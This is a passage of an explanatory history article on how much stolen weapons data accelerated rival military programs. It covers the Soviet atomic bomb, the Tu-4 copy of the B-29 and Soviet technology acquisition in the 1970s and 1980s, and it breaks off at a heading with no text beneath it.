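# How much stolen weapons data accelerated rival military programs

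## What it means for stolen data to speed up a weapons program

Governments have stolen weapons technology from one another for generations. Spies copy documents, front companies buy equipment in violation of export laws, technicians examine wreckage, and since around 2000 hackers have taken files in bulk from defense ministries and their contractors. A government that steals this technology wants to match a rival's weapon sooner or more cheaply than its own engineers otherwise could. Officials and scholars disagree about how often theft achieves this.

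Officials tend to think the savings are large. In September 1985 Caspar Weinberger, the American defense secretary, said that access to Western technology was advancing Soviet military programs "by several years", the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported. That month the Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), using the Soviet government's own accounts, that the Soviet government had saved 1.4 billion rubles in research costs between 1976 and 1980, or somewhat over $2 billion at the paper's conversion rate. In 2013 Frank Kendall, the head of weapons buying at the Pentagon, told senators that the theft of data from the F-35, an American stealth fighter, would "reduce the costs and lead time of our adversaries", according to Breaking Defense's *Top Official Admits F-35 Stealth Fighter Secrets Stolen* (2013).

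In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the international security scholars Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that imitation "no longer saves time or money", because modern weapons have grown so complex that a country needs an advanced arms industry of its own before it can copy them. Other scholars, including Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, replied in the same journal in *Correspondence* (2019).

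Part of the disagreement is over what counts as speeding up a program. Stolen data can reduce a country's research costs or improve its weapon without bringing that weapon into service any sooner.

### Acceleration

Stolen data accelerates a weapons program by however much sooner the country fields the weapon than it would have without the theft. If an aircraft enters service in 2017 and would otherwise have entered service in 2021, the theft accelerated it by four years. Historians can usually find the date a weapon entered service, but they have to estimate when it would have done so without the theft.

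Estimating how much time stolen data saved a weapons program requires estimating how long the program would have taken without it. The country might have spent more on research, hired foreign engineers, bought components legally or stolen data from someone else. Each of these options would reduce the time saved by the theft, so the number of years the victim spent producing the data is a poor guide to that saving.

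Economists have made at least one serious estimate of this kind, though for whole industries rather than weapons. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, studied the information that East German informants sent home from the West between 1970 and 1989, using a secret police database that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in a working paper of the same title, described sorting 189,725 items by industry and testing whether the productivity gap with West Germany narrowed more in the industries that had received more. They concluded that without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. The estimate also depends on what research East Germany would otherwise have done itself, because the espionage tended to crowd that research out. The historian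 Kristie Macrakis had argued that the whole effort failed, partly for that reason. Glitz and Meyersson found the same harm but judged the net effect positive.

A single fighter or missile doesn't provide comparable evidence, because no one ran the same program without the stolen files.

### What a thief can take

Stolen material comes in five broad kinds, and a thief who has one of them may still lack the other four.

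Requirements and performance figures specify what a weapon has to do, such as how far it must fly, how much it must carry and how faint its radar echo must be. They don't explain how to meet those targets, but they save the country that steals them from having to choose its own goals and from choosing impossible ones. Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that nobody starting a nuclear program now has to wonder whether a bomb can work. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Soviet planners took foreign figures seriously enough to compare every major project with the best Western technology before approving it.

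Design drawings reveal more, including dimensions, layout and the choice of components, so the thief can skip many of the studies and rejected sketches that came before. The Soviets estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter saved their aviation and radar industries about five years of development on a new radar and $55 million in research. The thief must still find the materials, build prototypes and test them. Gilli and Gilli recall in The Washington Post's *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019) that the Soviet Union obtained blueprints of Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, but made little progress with them because Soviet metallurgy was not advanced enough.

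Test results show which options failed and how far off the designers' calculations were, so they can save a thief whole rounds of trials. The Pentagon's list of Soviet acquisitions includes reports of tests on cold-rolled steel, which were used to improve the structural protection of warships. Such results are less useful the more the thief's design differs from the one the victim tested.

Manufacturing processes specify the temperatures, tolerances, tooling and order of steps used in production. When the American company McDonnell Douglas assembled airliners in Shanghai in the early 1990s, Chinese staff photographed and measured the machinery while the plant was empty, according to CSIS's *Does China's New J-20 Stealth Fighter Have American Technology?*. Such information spares the thief some of the trial and error between a working prototype and a reliable production line, which can be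 the most expensive part of a project. Engineers on the F-117, an early American stealth aircraft, estimated that the last 10 percent of the work accounted for 40 percent of the cost.

Physical parts can be reverse engineered, which means taking them apart or measuring them to work out how they were designed and made. A part shows its size and material, which a drawing may leave out, and sometimes the thief can simply install it. It shows much less about how it was manufactured. In 1985 the Pentagon expected the Soviets to have this difficulty in copying Western microchips, because they would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how they fitted together and then master the processing steps.

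A thief with all five kinds would still lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing the work and do not, or cannot, write down. Michael Polanyi, the chemist who introduced the concept, observed that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if the world's bomb designers retired without successors, building a bomb again would partly mean reinventing it. The United States had a smaller version of this problem when it set out in the 1990s to refurbish the warheads on its Trident missiles. It could not reproduce a material called Fogbank, because the people who had made it in the 1980s had left without recording how, and recovering the method took more than a decade and $69 million. Dennis gives another American example, the weapons laboratory founded at Livermore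 in 1952. Its designers had all the written knowledge of the older laboratory at Los Alamos, but their first two tests fizzled (they were also trying unfamiliar designs, so inexperience may not be the whole explanation). He thinks a lack of tacit knowledge seldom stops a program but leads to more early failures, higher costs and a later finish. The handicap can also fade. Copying DNA in the laboratory once depended on technicians with "golden hands", but laboratories can now buy a machine that does it.

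A thief's absorptive capacity is the laboratories, factories, skilled staff and past experience it has for understanding and using someone else's technology. The best figures on it concern legal purchases. The CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* (1984), a study of how the Soviet economy handled imported Western equipment, mostly for civilian industry, gives a usual interval of two to seven years between first interest and factory operation. Soviet chemical plants took an average of 6.7 years from the first inquiry to the start of production, about twice the Western time. Developing a process at home took them 15 years (measured to normal-capacity operation, a later stage), so even a slow absorber could gain a good deal. Priority defense projects moved faster. The CIA analysts also warned that engineers who study a machine without having designed one may be ill prepared to develop it further, which applies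 to thieves as much as to buyers. Countries with more capacity seem to get more from what they steal. Glitz and Meyersson found larger gains in the East German industries that were already close to the West German frontier. In *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, his 2014 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the technology and security analyst James Lewis attributed China's better weapons to improved domestic manufacturing combined with foreign technology.

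### The critical path

Even if the thief has good material and the capacity to use it, the weapon may not arrive any sooner. A weapons program consists of many tasks that run in parallel, and the slowest chain of dependent tasks, called the critical path, determines when the program finishes.

If a country needs 12 years to develop a fighter's airframe and 18 to develop its engine, and works on both in parallel, the aircraft will be ready in year 18. Stolen drawings of a rival's airframe might cut the airframe work to 8 years. That would save four years of airframe work and perhaps a great deal of money, but it would not speed up the program, because the engine would still take 18 years.

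If the country can buy a suitable engine abroad, the same drawings bring the fighter forward by four years. It arrives in year 8 instead of year 12, when the airframe would have been ready without the theft.

If the airframe takes *A* years and the engine, developed in parallel, takes *E* years, the aircraft is ready after max(*A*, *E*) years. Stolen data speeds up the program only if it shortens the longer task, and only until the other task becomes the longer one. If the airframe takes 12 years and the engine 18, stolen data that cut the engine to 10 years would bring the aircraft forward by six years, not eight, because the airframe would still take 12.

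The 1985 paper from the Office of the Secretary of Defense reported that Western technology took up to two years off the acquisition cycle for Soviet projects at an advanced stage, and up to five years off for projects at an earlier stage. It also said that the basic time for fielding advanced Soviet weapons "remains about the same". These statements can both be true if the shortened stages were not the ones that determined when weapons were fielded. Or the Soviets may have used the gain to improve quality. The Los Angeles Times reported that, of the roughly 5,000 projects that benefited each year, 27 percent dropped or shortened a research stage, while 66 percent raised the technical level of the work. Under either explanation, Weinberger's "several years" refers to time saved in research, not to earlier fielding of weapons.

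A fair estimate therefore also has to compare weapons of equal performance. If stolen data gives a fighter a much better radar but the fighter still arrives on schedule, the country may have a fighter of that quality years earlier than it otherwise would.

### Four tests

Four tests help to turn a suspicion of theft into an estimate of acceleration.

How much stolen data speeds up a weapons program depends first on whether it arrives before the program's engineers have fixed their own design. Drawings that arrive later can change little without forcing expensive rework. The Soviet figures fit this pattern, showing larger savings for projects at an early stage. In their essay for The Washington Post, however, Gilli and Gilli argue that foreign data help most when a country is "almost there" and faces one last hurdle, such as how to produce a particular material. Both claims can be true if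 they concern different kinds of data, since an airframe drawing is worth most at the start, while manufacturing instructions may be worth most near the end.

Another test is whether the product shows a specific trace of the stolen design. A shared arbitrary detail is much stronger evidence than a similar outline, since two teams with the same mission and the same physics can draw similar aircraft independently. The Soviet KR580IK80A microprocessor, for example, kept part of the number of the American chip it was modeled on, the Intel 8080A. Traces that plain are rare, and a thief that understands the stolen design can redraw it. As CSIS puts it, nobody should expect a Chinese fighter to contain parts stamped "made in USA", so the lack of a trace does not rule out the use of stolen data.

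The stolen data must also have helped with the work that determined when the weapon was finished. Judging this requires knowing which part of the weapon was finished last and whether the country could buy that part abroad.

The remaining test is how long comparable programs took without theft. CSIS uses the noise of nuclear submarines as an example. The United States and the Soviet Union needed several decades to quiet theirs, while China achieved similar results in roughly half the time, even though it is usually rather slower than others with advanced technology. This is reason to suspect espionage, but not to credit it with all the time saved, because a latecomer also starts with better computers and a larger published literature, and knows it can be done.

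### Terabytes and motives

None of these tests uses the amount of data stolen, which is often the only number made public. In 2011 William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, said intruders had taken 24,000 files from a defense contractor. He would not name the weapon, and he said the breach "did not necessarily" set its development back, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Accounts of Chinese hacking cite a total of more than 50 terabytes. Such totals are a poor measure of time saved, because a terabyte can consist of duplicates and old email, and a single page with the right furnace temperature might save a year.

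In the cases anyone has been able to examine, most of the stolen material mattered little. The Soviet program collected over 400,000 technical documents and more than 30,000 pieces of hardware between 1976 and 1980, and used about a fifth of the documents and half of the hardware. It fully met some 3,500 requests from industry in those years, but the Soviets counted only 5 to 10 percent of these among the most significant for military research. Glitz and Meyersson found that in East Germany, too, relatively few high-quality items produced most of the gain.

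The people who know most about how much stolen data helped also have reasons to misstate it. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Soviet managers tended to inflate the savings to enhance their own role, but the office still thought the totals were conservative because they probably left out capital costs. In public, a government that stole data has a motive to understate the gain, because it wants to deny the theft and take credit for the engineering. Victims can err in either direction. Weinberger's department published its figures as part of a campaign to protect Western technology, and large losses strengthened its argument. An official who has to defend an expensive weapon would rather the damage looked small. At the hearing where Kendall conceded that theft was saving America's adversaries time and money, he also assured the senators that the classified material was well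 protected.

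## The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States dropped two on Japan. Soviet designers had copied the American plutonium bomb that destroyed Nagasaki from a description a spy had given them. A review in the CIA's journal calls the test the "direct result" of Soviet infiltration of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program. In *The Khariton version* (Khariton and Smirnov, 1993), Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, rejected the claim that spies rather than physicists were responsible for it. Most estimates of the time espionage saved range from six months to two years, which is plausible given the dates of the Soviet program.

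An atomic bomb needs a few kilograms of fissile material, either plutonium or uranium enriched in the isotope uranium-235. The simplest design, the gun, fires one piece of this material into another so that together they can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The harder design, implosion, uses high explosive around the material to squeeze it from all sides at almost the same moment. Both materials are hard to get. Uranium-235 is a small fraction of natural uranium and is difficult to separate from the rest, and plutonium has to be made in a nuclear reactor and then extracted chemically from intensely radioactive fuel.

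### What the spies delivered, and when

Soviet physicists had made a good start before any stolen paper reached them. They built Europe's first cyclotron, a particle accelerator, and in 1940 two of them discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously (Shamberg, *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, 2001). Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich worked out the conditions for a chain reaction. In a paper that the war kept from publication, they calculated that 10 kilograms of material would be enough for a bomb, according to the historian David Holloway (*David Holloway's Interview*, 2018). The work stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941. Khariton and Smirnov later pointed to it when they defended the physicists' share of the credit, according to *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993).

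That autumn Moscow received the findings of the MAUD committee, a group of physicists who had advised the British government that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. Holloway names John Cairncross as the source. Shamberg credits Donald Maclean with an earlier message about a British committee meeting that September. Cairncross and Maclean both belonged to the Cambridge Five, a ring of Britons who spied for the Soviet Union. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the Soviet secret police, suspected a trap because the ring's information seemed too good. The German army was also advancing on Moscow, so a weapon that might be ready in three years was not urgent.

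Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist chosen to lead it, read the MAUD material that autumn and reported that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. According to *Trinity at Dubna* (Reed and Kramish, 1996), an account of a reunion of Soviet bomb veterans, Soviet intelligence delivered detailed information on plutonium in the first half of 1943, and plutonium soon became the preferred route to a bomb.

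The most valuable material came from Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bombs. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, joined the British bomb work in the summer of 1941, according to the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs*, and moved to Los Alamos in 1944. He told the Soviets that plutonium made in reactors splits spontaneously at a troublesome rate, which was new to them because they had no plutonium to measure. In June 1945, a month before the first American test, he gave them a sketch of the implosion bomb with measurements and a detailed description, according to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (Mackenzie and Spinardi, 1995).

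Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, separately passed on the implosion idea, according to MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*. His material let Moscow check what Fuchs was sending. American codebreakers later read some of the Soviet cables about the spies in a project called Venona, and Fuchs confessed in January 1950. *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (Holloway, 1996) reports that documents from the Russian archives show Fuchs had passed on more than he admitted.

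For several years the Soviets made little use of the intelligence they had. Kurchatov's laboratory employed 74 people in April 1944, of whom 25 were scientists. In May 1945 he and Beria asked Stalin for another 400, still a small request. Stalin made the bomb the country's first priority only on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. Moscow had by then had the British findings for almost four years, so the date a secret arrived is weak evidence of how much time it saved.

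### Kurchatov's hints and Beria's suspicions

Stalin's decree put Beria in charge of the project and of all atomic espionage abroad. A new office under him, Bureau No. 2, translated and sorted the stolen papers. Kurchatov saw them and Khariton saw some, but most of the scientists didn't know they existed.

Kurchatov therefore had to pass on what he had learned without saying where it came from. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), quoting Holloway's book, describes him proposing promising lines of research and mentioning ideas in meetings and seminars. His colleagues admired his intuition, or assumed that another Soviet group had already worked on the same problem. They then did the research themselves. The stolen papers helped him tell when a group was heading the wrong way, and the group's own results could show whether the papers were genuine. This was slower than handing out the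 documents, but the scientists came to understand what they were building.

Beria knew no physics and distrusted the physicists. He asked how he could be sure Kurchatov's experimental reactor was running when it started up in December 1946. When another scientist invited him to feel the warmth of a piece of plutonium, Beria replied that someone could have heated it. After the 1949 test, he sought out Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a physicist who had watched the American tests in the Pacific in 1946, and asked whether the explosion looked the same. An American design that had already worked gave Beria a standard to hold his own scientists to.

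### Why they copied a design they could improve

Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly and had information about a design that worked. According to Reed and Kramish, the scientists disliked relying on it but believed they would be executed if they failed. In one story, Beria drew up a list of the punishments each man would receive if the test failed. Holloway doubts that the list existed but thinks the story shows how the scientists understood their position. A failed copy would also have been easier to diagnose than a failed design of their own, because they could look for a fault in the workmanship without wondering whether the idea was wrong.

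Soviet designers tested their own bomb on 24 September 1951. It was half the diameter and two-thirds the weight of the copy of the American bomb they had tested in 1949, and produced twice the yield with significantly less plutonium and uranium. Lev Altshuler, one of the designers, saw it as evidence of how well they could do when allowed to use their own technology. Reed and Kramish date the start of this work to after the first test. Such a large improvement within two years suggests that the designers already had a good idea in 1949 of how to improve on the American design.

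The 1951 test is strong evidence that a lack of talent was not why the Soviets copied. It is weaker evidence that they could have built the better bomb first, because by 1951 they had learned to make plutonium parts and had seen an implosion bomb work. The copied design was already obsolete when Khariton accepted the first three production bombs built to it in December 1951. Estimates of how much time the spies saved generally refer to the 1949 test, but the Soviet Union had no production-line weapons until more than two years after that test.

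Even copying took a great deal of work. MacKenzie and Spinardi use the Soviet case in their argument about tacit knowledge, which begins with how badly the Americans had underestimated the work of building a bomb. MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* that in 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the bomb's theoretical problems. The laboratory's first staffing plan called for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000.

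Many of them worked on problems that had looked trivial in advance. They had to mold high explosive into precise shapes without cracks or bubbles, make detonators fire almost simultaneously, and find crucibles that could hold molten plutonium. Fuchs could tell the Soviets how the parts of the bomb fitted together, which spared them much of the search for a workable arrangement. Their technicians still needed practice in casting explosives, and their designers still had to measure the speed and pressure of detonations and find out how plutonium behaves when compressed.

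MacKenzie and Spinardi observe that the Soviets took four years to copy the American bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to build the original. Britain's copy also took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though Britain had both documents and scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Both cases show that having the plans is not enough to build a bomb. The plans may still have saved time, because neither country would necessarily have matched the American pace without them. The Soviet Union had lost some 26 or 27 million people and much of its industry in the war, so four years may have been quick.

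### Uranium, reactors and plutonium

Much of the four years went into producing plutonium. Whatever the spies delivered, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build a reactor large enough to make plutonium in quantity, and build a plant to separate the plutonium from the spent fuel. Each step depended on the one before, and this sequence determined how soon the bomb could be ready. Reed and Kramish give the dates.

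| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| First chain reaction in the experimental reactor | 25 December 1946 |
| Production reactor starts up | 10 June 1948 |
| Separation plant receives its first irradiated fuel | 22 December 1948 |
| First plutonium metal, 8.7 grams | End of March 1949 |
| Enough plutonium for one bomb | End of June 1949 |
| Test | 29 August 1949 |

The designers tested their bomb about two months after there was enough plutonium for it, and deliveries of the metal continued into August. If they had finished the design in 1947, they would have had no plutonium to put in it.

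The Soviet project was first short of uranium, with about five tonnes on hand in 1945 and few known deposits in the country. Soviet scientists sent to occupied Germany found a hidden store, which Holloway puts at a hundred tons of uranium oxide and Reed and Kramish at 45 tonnes of uranium. Kurchatov thought the find saved a year in building the experimental reactor. That is as much time as some estimates say all the atomic spies saved, although good intelligence also helped the search party. The production reactor then needed 150 tonnes. More than 250 teams searched the Soviet Union for ore, and much of the early supply came from mines in Eastern Europe, where some 200,000 people were working for the project by 1951.

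The reactor stood in a pit 40 meters deep, which thousands of prisoners helped to dig. It needed 365 tonnes of graphite pure enough not to absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going, and this graphite was very hard to produce. Faults later forced the engineers to shut the reactor down, which Holloway counts among the reasons for the delay.

Separating the plutonium went worse. The Radium Institute in Leningrad had devised a chemical process that it expected to purify the plutonium by a factor of a million. The actual factor was 860, and chemists had to redevelop the process from scratch, with university laboratory equipment and no radiation shielding. Liya Sokhina, a young chemist at the plant, recalled that only 40 percent of the plutonium metal made it through fabrication. Some of the plutonium burned and scattered as dust, which she collected from the rafters with a broom and a bag.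 In 1949 more than 30 percent of the workers at the separation plant received between 100 and 400 rads, compared with an American limit of 5 a year in the 1990s. She said that American secrets had helped, but that Soviet scientists had to do the hard and dangerous work of producing the plutonium.

Spies could still have saved time, because they told the Soviets which chain to build. Knowing in 1943 that plutonium was promising helped Kurchatov choose it. Intelligence sources also warned him about xenon, a gas that builds up inside a running reactor, absorbs neutrons and can stop the reaction, so his engineers gave the reactor enough margin to overcome it. Without the warning, they might have built a reactor that kept shutting itself down and lost months finding out why. Soviet scientists admitted that the intelligence had helped them avoid false trails, according to History Today's *Catching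 Fuchs*.

This help probably saved the Soviets less time than it could have. They did not fully trust it, and Holloway says that they pursued every path to fissile material at once, as the Americans had. In December 1945 they opened a laboratory for a different type of reactor and two design bureaus for enriching uranium by two different methods. Vladimir Barkovsky, who ran technical intelligence in London during the war, said at the veterans' reunion that the Soviets had connections into the American production plants but found it virtually impossible to steal the details of reprocessing and metallurgy. His admission carries some weight because he had reason to exaggerate what spies achieved.

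The Soviet Union took 32 months to get from its first chain reaction to its first test, and the United States took 31. Espionage may still have saved the Soviets time after their experimental reactor was running. The Americans had designed their bomb and built their plants at the same time, with the world's largest industrial economy behind them. The Soviet Union was poorer and may have needed the stolen information to keep the same pace.

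### How much time the theft saved

One possible way to estimate how much time espionage saved the Soviets is to compare American forecasts with the date of the first Soviet test, August 1949. In 1946, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets might have a bomb some time between 1950 and 1953, according to History Today. Weeks before the test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most probable date, according to MiGFlug. Measured against the CIA's forecast, the saving was almost four years.

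That figure is too high, because the forecasters were wrong about more than espionage. Reed and Kramish attribute the American belief that a Soviet bomb was decades away to the shortage of uranium. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium. The Soviets then searched for uranium and found what they needed. Even with the stolen design, they finished the bomb two years after Kurchatov's first target of 1947.

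Better-informed people give smaller figures. History Today cites a recent estimate that Fuchs brought the bomb forward by six months to two years. Weapons and Warfare, a history website, credits Fuchs and Hall together with speeding it up by a year or two. A Russian article posted on Libmonster reports that many competent scientists think Fuchs's information saved a year at most. Barkovsky agreed that intelligence had accelerated the first test but denied that it had played the most important role. Holloway, who used interviews with participants and newly opened archives for *Stalin and the Bomb* (2008, first published in 1994), said in his 2018 interview that Soviet physicists could have proceeded without the intelligence, though he thought they would have been slower.

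The history of the American bomb offers one possible basis for a figure of this size. Los Alamos originally planned a gun-type plutonium bomb. In the spring of 1944 its scientists discovered that reactor-made plutonium gave off so many stray neutrons that such a bomb would fizzle. They abandoned the design in July and tested an implosion bomb a year later. Without information from Fuchs and Hall, Soviet designers might have started with the same gun design and discovered the problem only when they had reactor-made plutonium of their own.

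The Soviets produced their first plutonium metal in March 1949. If they had then needed one year to develop implosion, as Los Alamos did after it dropped the gun design, they would have tested a bomb in about March 1950, seven months later than they did. If they had needed two years, the delay would have been 19 months. This rough estimate could be too high or too low. Tiny samples from the experimental reactor might have revealed the problem with the gun design earlier, especially to physicists who had discovered spontaneous fission in uranium. On the other hand, Los Alamos had been studying implosion before July 1944 and had extraordinary people to work on it.

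The Soviets could also have built a gun-type uranium bomb, which does not require implosion. Holloway says this would have been their first bomb if they had obtained highly enriched uranium sooner, but they had none until 1951. Without the implosion design, they might therefore have tested a uranium bomb in 1951 or soon after, so the design saved them at most about two years or a little more. Espionage as a whole could have saved more time, because stolen information may also have helped with enrichment, and the warning about xenon and the early advice on plutonium would add to the saving.

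### Good conditions for a thief

Few countries that later stole weapons data had as many advantages. The stolen design was small enough for one well-placed physicist to describe, and the Soviets had people who could understand it. Barkovsky stressed that the information was useful only to scientists competent to interpret it. Stalin told Kurchatov in January 1946 to spare no expense, and by 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, including miners and construction workers. With that support, stolen designs were unlikely to go unused for lack of money or authority.

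The Soviets also knew that the bomb worked, and much of that knowledge was public. Hiroshima had demonstrated it, and in August 1945 the American government released the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project that became a textbook for Soviet scientists. But as Dennis notes, the report contained little about the plutonium bomb. Spies supplied that information before the Soviets had settled on a design of their own.

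Fuchs was much less useful to the Soviets when he passed on an untested idea. In 1948 he gave them an account of American thinking about the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to ignite a far larger explosion. The Soviets set up two groups to study the problem, and only Zeldovich's received the stolen material. Andrei Sakharov, who worked in the other group under the physicist Igor Tamm, came up with the layered design that the Soviet Union tested successfully in August 1953.

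The American scheme that Fuchs had described did not work, but Soviet scientists kept trying to make a bomb from it until early 1954, according to Holloway, who cites archival research by the Russian weapons designer German Goncharov. The American physicist Hans Bethe had argued in 1952 that a Soviet program based on Fuchs's information would fail just as the American one had. Intelligence did, however, prompt the Soviets to pursue a hydrogen bomb. Earlier reports from the United States had first interested them in the weapon, and the 1948 account led them to set up the two design groups. Fuchs also disclosed the idea of using radiation to drive an implosion, which turned out to be central to the successful American design, but neither the Soviets nor the Americans understood its importance when he passed it on.

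## Soviet copying from the Tu-4 bomber to the 1980s

The Tu-4 bomber, which dropped the first Soviet air-delivered atomic bomb in October 1951, was also a copy. Soviet engineers developed it by taking apart an American B-29, the type that bombed Hiroshima. They obtained the B-29 without spies, after four came down in the Soviet Far East in 1944 following raids on Japanese targets. One crashed and three landed. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and later smuggled them out through Iran, but kept the aircraft. The United States had ignored an earlier Soviet request for 120 B-29s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). The American B-29 program had cost about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project.

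Stalin had no modern long-range bomber and was unhappy with the one that Andrei Tupolev, a leading aircraft designer, was developing, because it was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. In June 1945 Stalin ordered Tupolev to copy the B-29 instead and gave him two years.

### Taking a B-29 apart

Tupolev's staff dismantled one aircraft in the reverse order of its assembly by Boeing. They kept another on the ground for reference and took parts from the wreck, while the remaining B-29 kept flying to gather data and train crews. They measured, weighed, photographed and described each of the thousands of parts, including the fasteners, and analyzed its material. Draftsmen worked around the clock to turn the results into about 105,000 drawings, converting every dimension from inches to metric units.

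For the conversion, Tupolev's engineers had to work out how strong each aluminum part needed to be before choosing a sheet for it, because Soviet mills rolled aluminum in metric thicknesses and could not switch to American ones. If only 1.5- and 2-millimeter sheet were available, for example, a part designed for one-sixteenth-inch (1.59-millimeter) sheet would have to be about 6 percent thinner, and therefore weaker, or 26 percent thicker, and therefore heavier. Always choosing the thicker sheet would have made the bomber far too heavy, but the engineers kept it within one percent of its planned weight.

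Many of the materials were also new to Soviet industry, and the plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants were especially difficult. The remote-control system that aimed and fired the guns was probably the hardest to copy. The B-29's crew sat in pressurized compartments, which ruled out large openings for guns, so General Electric had built analog computers to do the aiming. Soviet factories had never made many of the switches and other parts the computers needed.

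The engine was easier because Soviet factories had for years built engines under license from Wright, the American company that made the B-29's engines. Tupolev could use a Soviet engine, the 2,300-horsepower Shvetsov ASh-73TK, which had some of the same early faults as the American one, including fires. If the Soviets had needed to develop a suitable engine from scratch, that work might well have determined how long the whole project took.

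Stalin wanted an exact copy and allowed only a few exceptions, such as the engines and larger guns. Some suppliers lobbied for their own products, but Tupolev held them to the Boeing sample because changing one part could force changes to others. He also had reason to fear that Beria, who enforced the deadline, might take even a harmless improvement for treason. The secret police had arrested Tupolev in 1937 on an absurd charge of selling an aircraft design to the Germans.

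About 900 factories and research institutes worked on the Tu-4. At the main plant in Kazan, thousands of workers learned new skills while working 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week. The first Tu-4 left the factory on 28 February 1947 and flew on 19 May, 23 months after Stalin's order. Boeing had taken about 25 months, from the American army's order for prototypes in August 1940 to the first flight in September 1942, so the copy was only about two months quicker. But Soviet industry started from further behind, and its first Tu-4 was a production aircraft rather than a prototype like Boeing's first B-29.

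### A useful bomber for a few years

The Soviet air force had more than 270 Tu-4s by 1950, but the design was badly outclassed little more than four years after its first flight. In October 1951, MiG-15 jet fighters inflicted such heavy losses over North Korea on American B-29s, the bomber the Tu-4 copied, that the United States Air Force stopped sending them out by day. The MiG-15 used a Soviet copy of a British engine, the Rolls-Royce Nene, which Britain had sold to the Soviet Union after the war. The Tu-4 remained in service in other roles, including as a tanker and reconnaissance aircraft.

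Copying the B-29 to make the Tu-4 appears to have given the Soviet Union a nuclear bomber force two or three years early, if it could have built its next medium bomber, the jet-powered Tu-16, on the same schedule without the Tu-4. The Soviets had no production-line atomic bombs until December 1951, so a bomber that arrived a year later than the Tu-4 would still have been ready before the bombs were. The Tu-16 entered service in 1954. Air & Space Forces Magazine argues that without the Tu-4 the Soviet Union could not have delivered nuclear weapons for many years, which would make the gain larger.

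They probably could not have kept to that schedule, because Soviet industry learned a great deal from building the Tu-4. Parts suppliers had to work to the standards of a much more advanced aircraft, and they learned how. Tupolev used his bureau's new knowledge to build an airliner, the Tu-70, which flew in November 1946, six months before the bomber. His way of coordinating hundreds of suppliers later became a model for the Soviet space program. These gains outlasted the Tu-4's service as a frontline bomber, though nobody can say how many years they saved.

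### The commission's shopping lists

By the 1970s the Soviet Union was copying Western technology on a much larger scale, with standing procedures. Western governments learned the details from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who evaluated stolen technology and began passing documents to French intelligence, which called him Farewell, around 1981. Gus Weiss reports in *The Farewell Dossier* that Vetrov photographed some 4,000 KGB documents and that President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981. The Soviets executed Vetrov in 1983. Many of the figures that the Office of the Secretary of Defense published in 1985 seem to come from his files.

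Engineers at design bureaus in 12 industries listed the foreign equipment and documents they wanted and sent the lists to the Military Industrial Commission (VPK, its Russian initials), which included the heads of the main arms-making ministries. The commission approved the requests, set spending limits and priorities, and divided the work among the KGB, Soviet military intelligence (the GRU), other Soviet agencies and Eastern European spy services. It would pay over 50,000 rubles for documents on the American space shuttle's control system and over 200,000 for research on missile defense. Another Soviet body then monitored how well industry used the acquired material.

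In the early 1980s, the Soviet electronics industry requested an American machine for testing computer memory, made by Fairchild. Soviet collectors obtained one and engineers copied its design, which saved several hundred man-years of work, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The original could also help them test and copy Western chips.

The same office reported that over 4,000 military research projects a year benefited from the material in the late 1970s, and more than 5,000 a year in the early 1980s. The material changed the technical approach in about a hundred projects a year, and several hundred others began because of it.

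About three-quarters of the roughly 100,000 documents the Soviets acquired each year were openly available, since about 90 percent were unclassified and only 10 to 20 percent of those were under corporate or government controls. The Soviets read publications by NASA, the American space agency, for their own shuttle and went to conferences on radar and lasers. But about three-quarters of the items they judged most significant were probably classified, embargoed or under some other control, and the intelligence services helped to obtain about 90 percent of them.

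A separate program bought equipment in quantity for factories, often through Western dealers who hid the destination behind front companies. Over about a decade, the Soviets acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western equipment for making microelectronics, some of it legally. Richard Mueller, a West German dealer, once ran more than 75 firms in countries including Austria, Britain and the United States. In 1983, Swedish and West German authorities seized much of his best-known shipment, a set of large American computers for designing chips, before it could reach the Soviet Union.

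### How far to believe the savings

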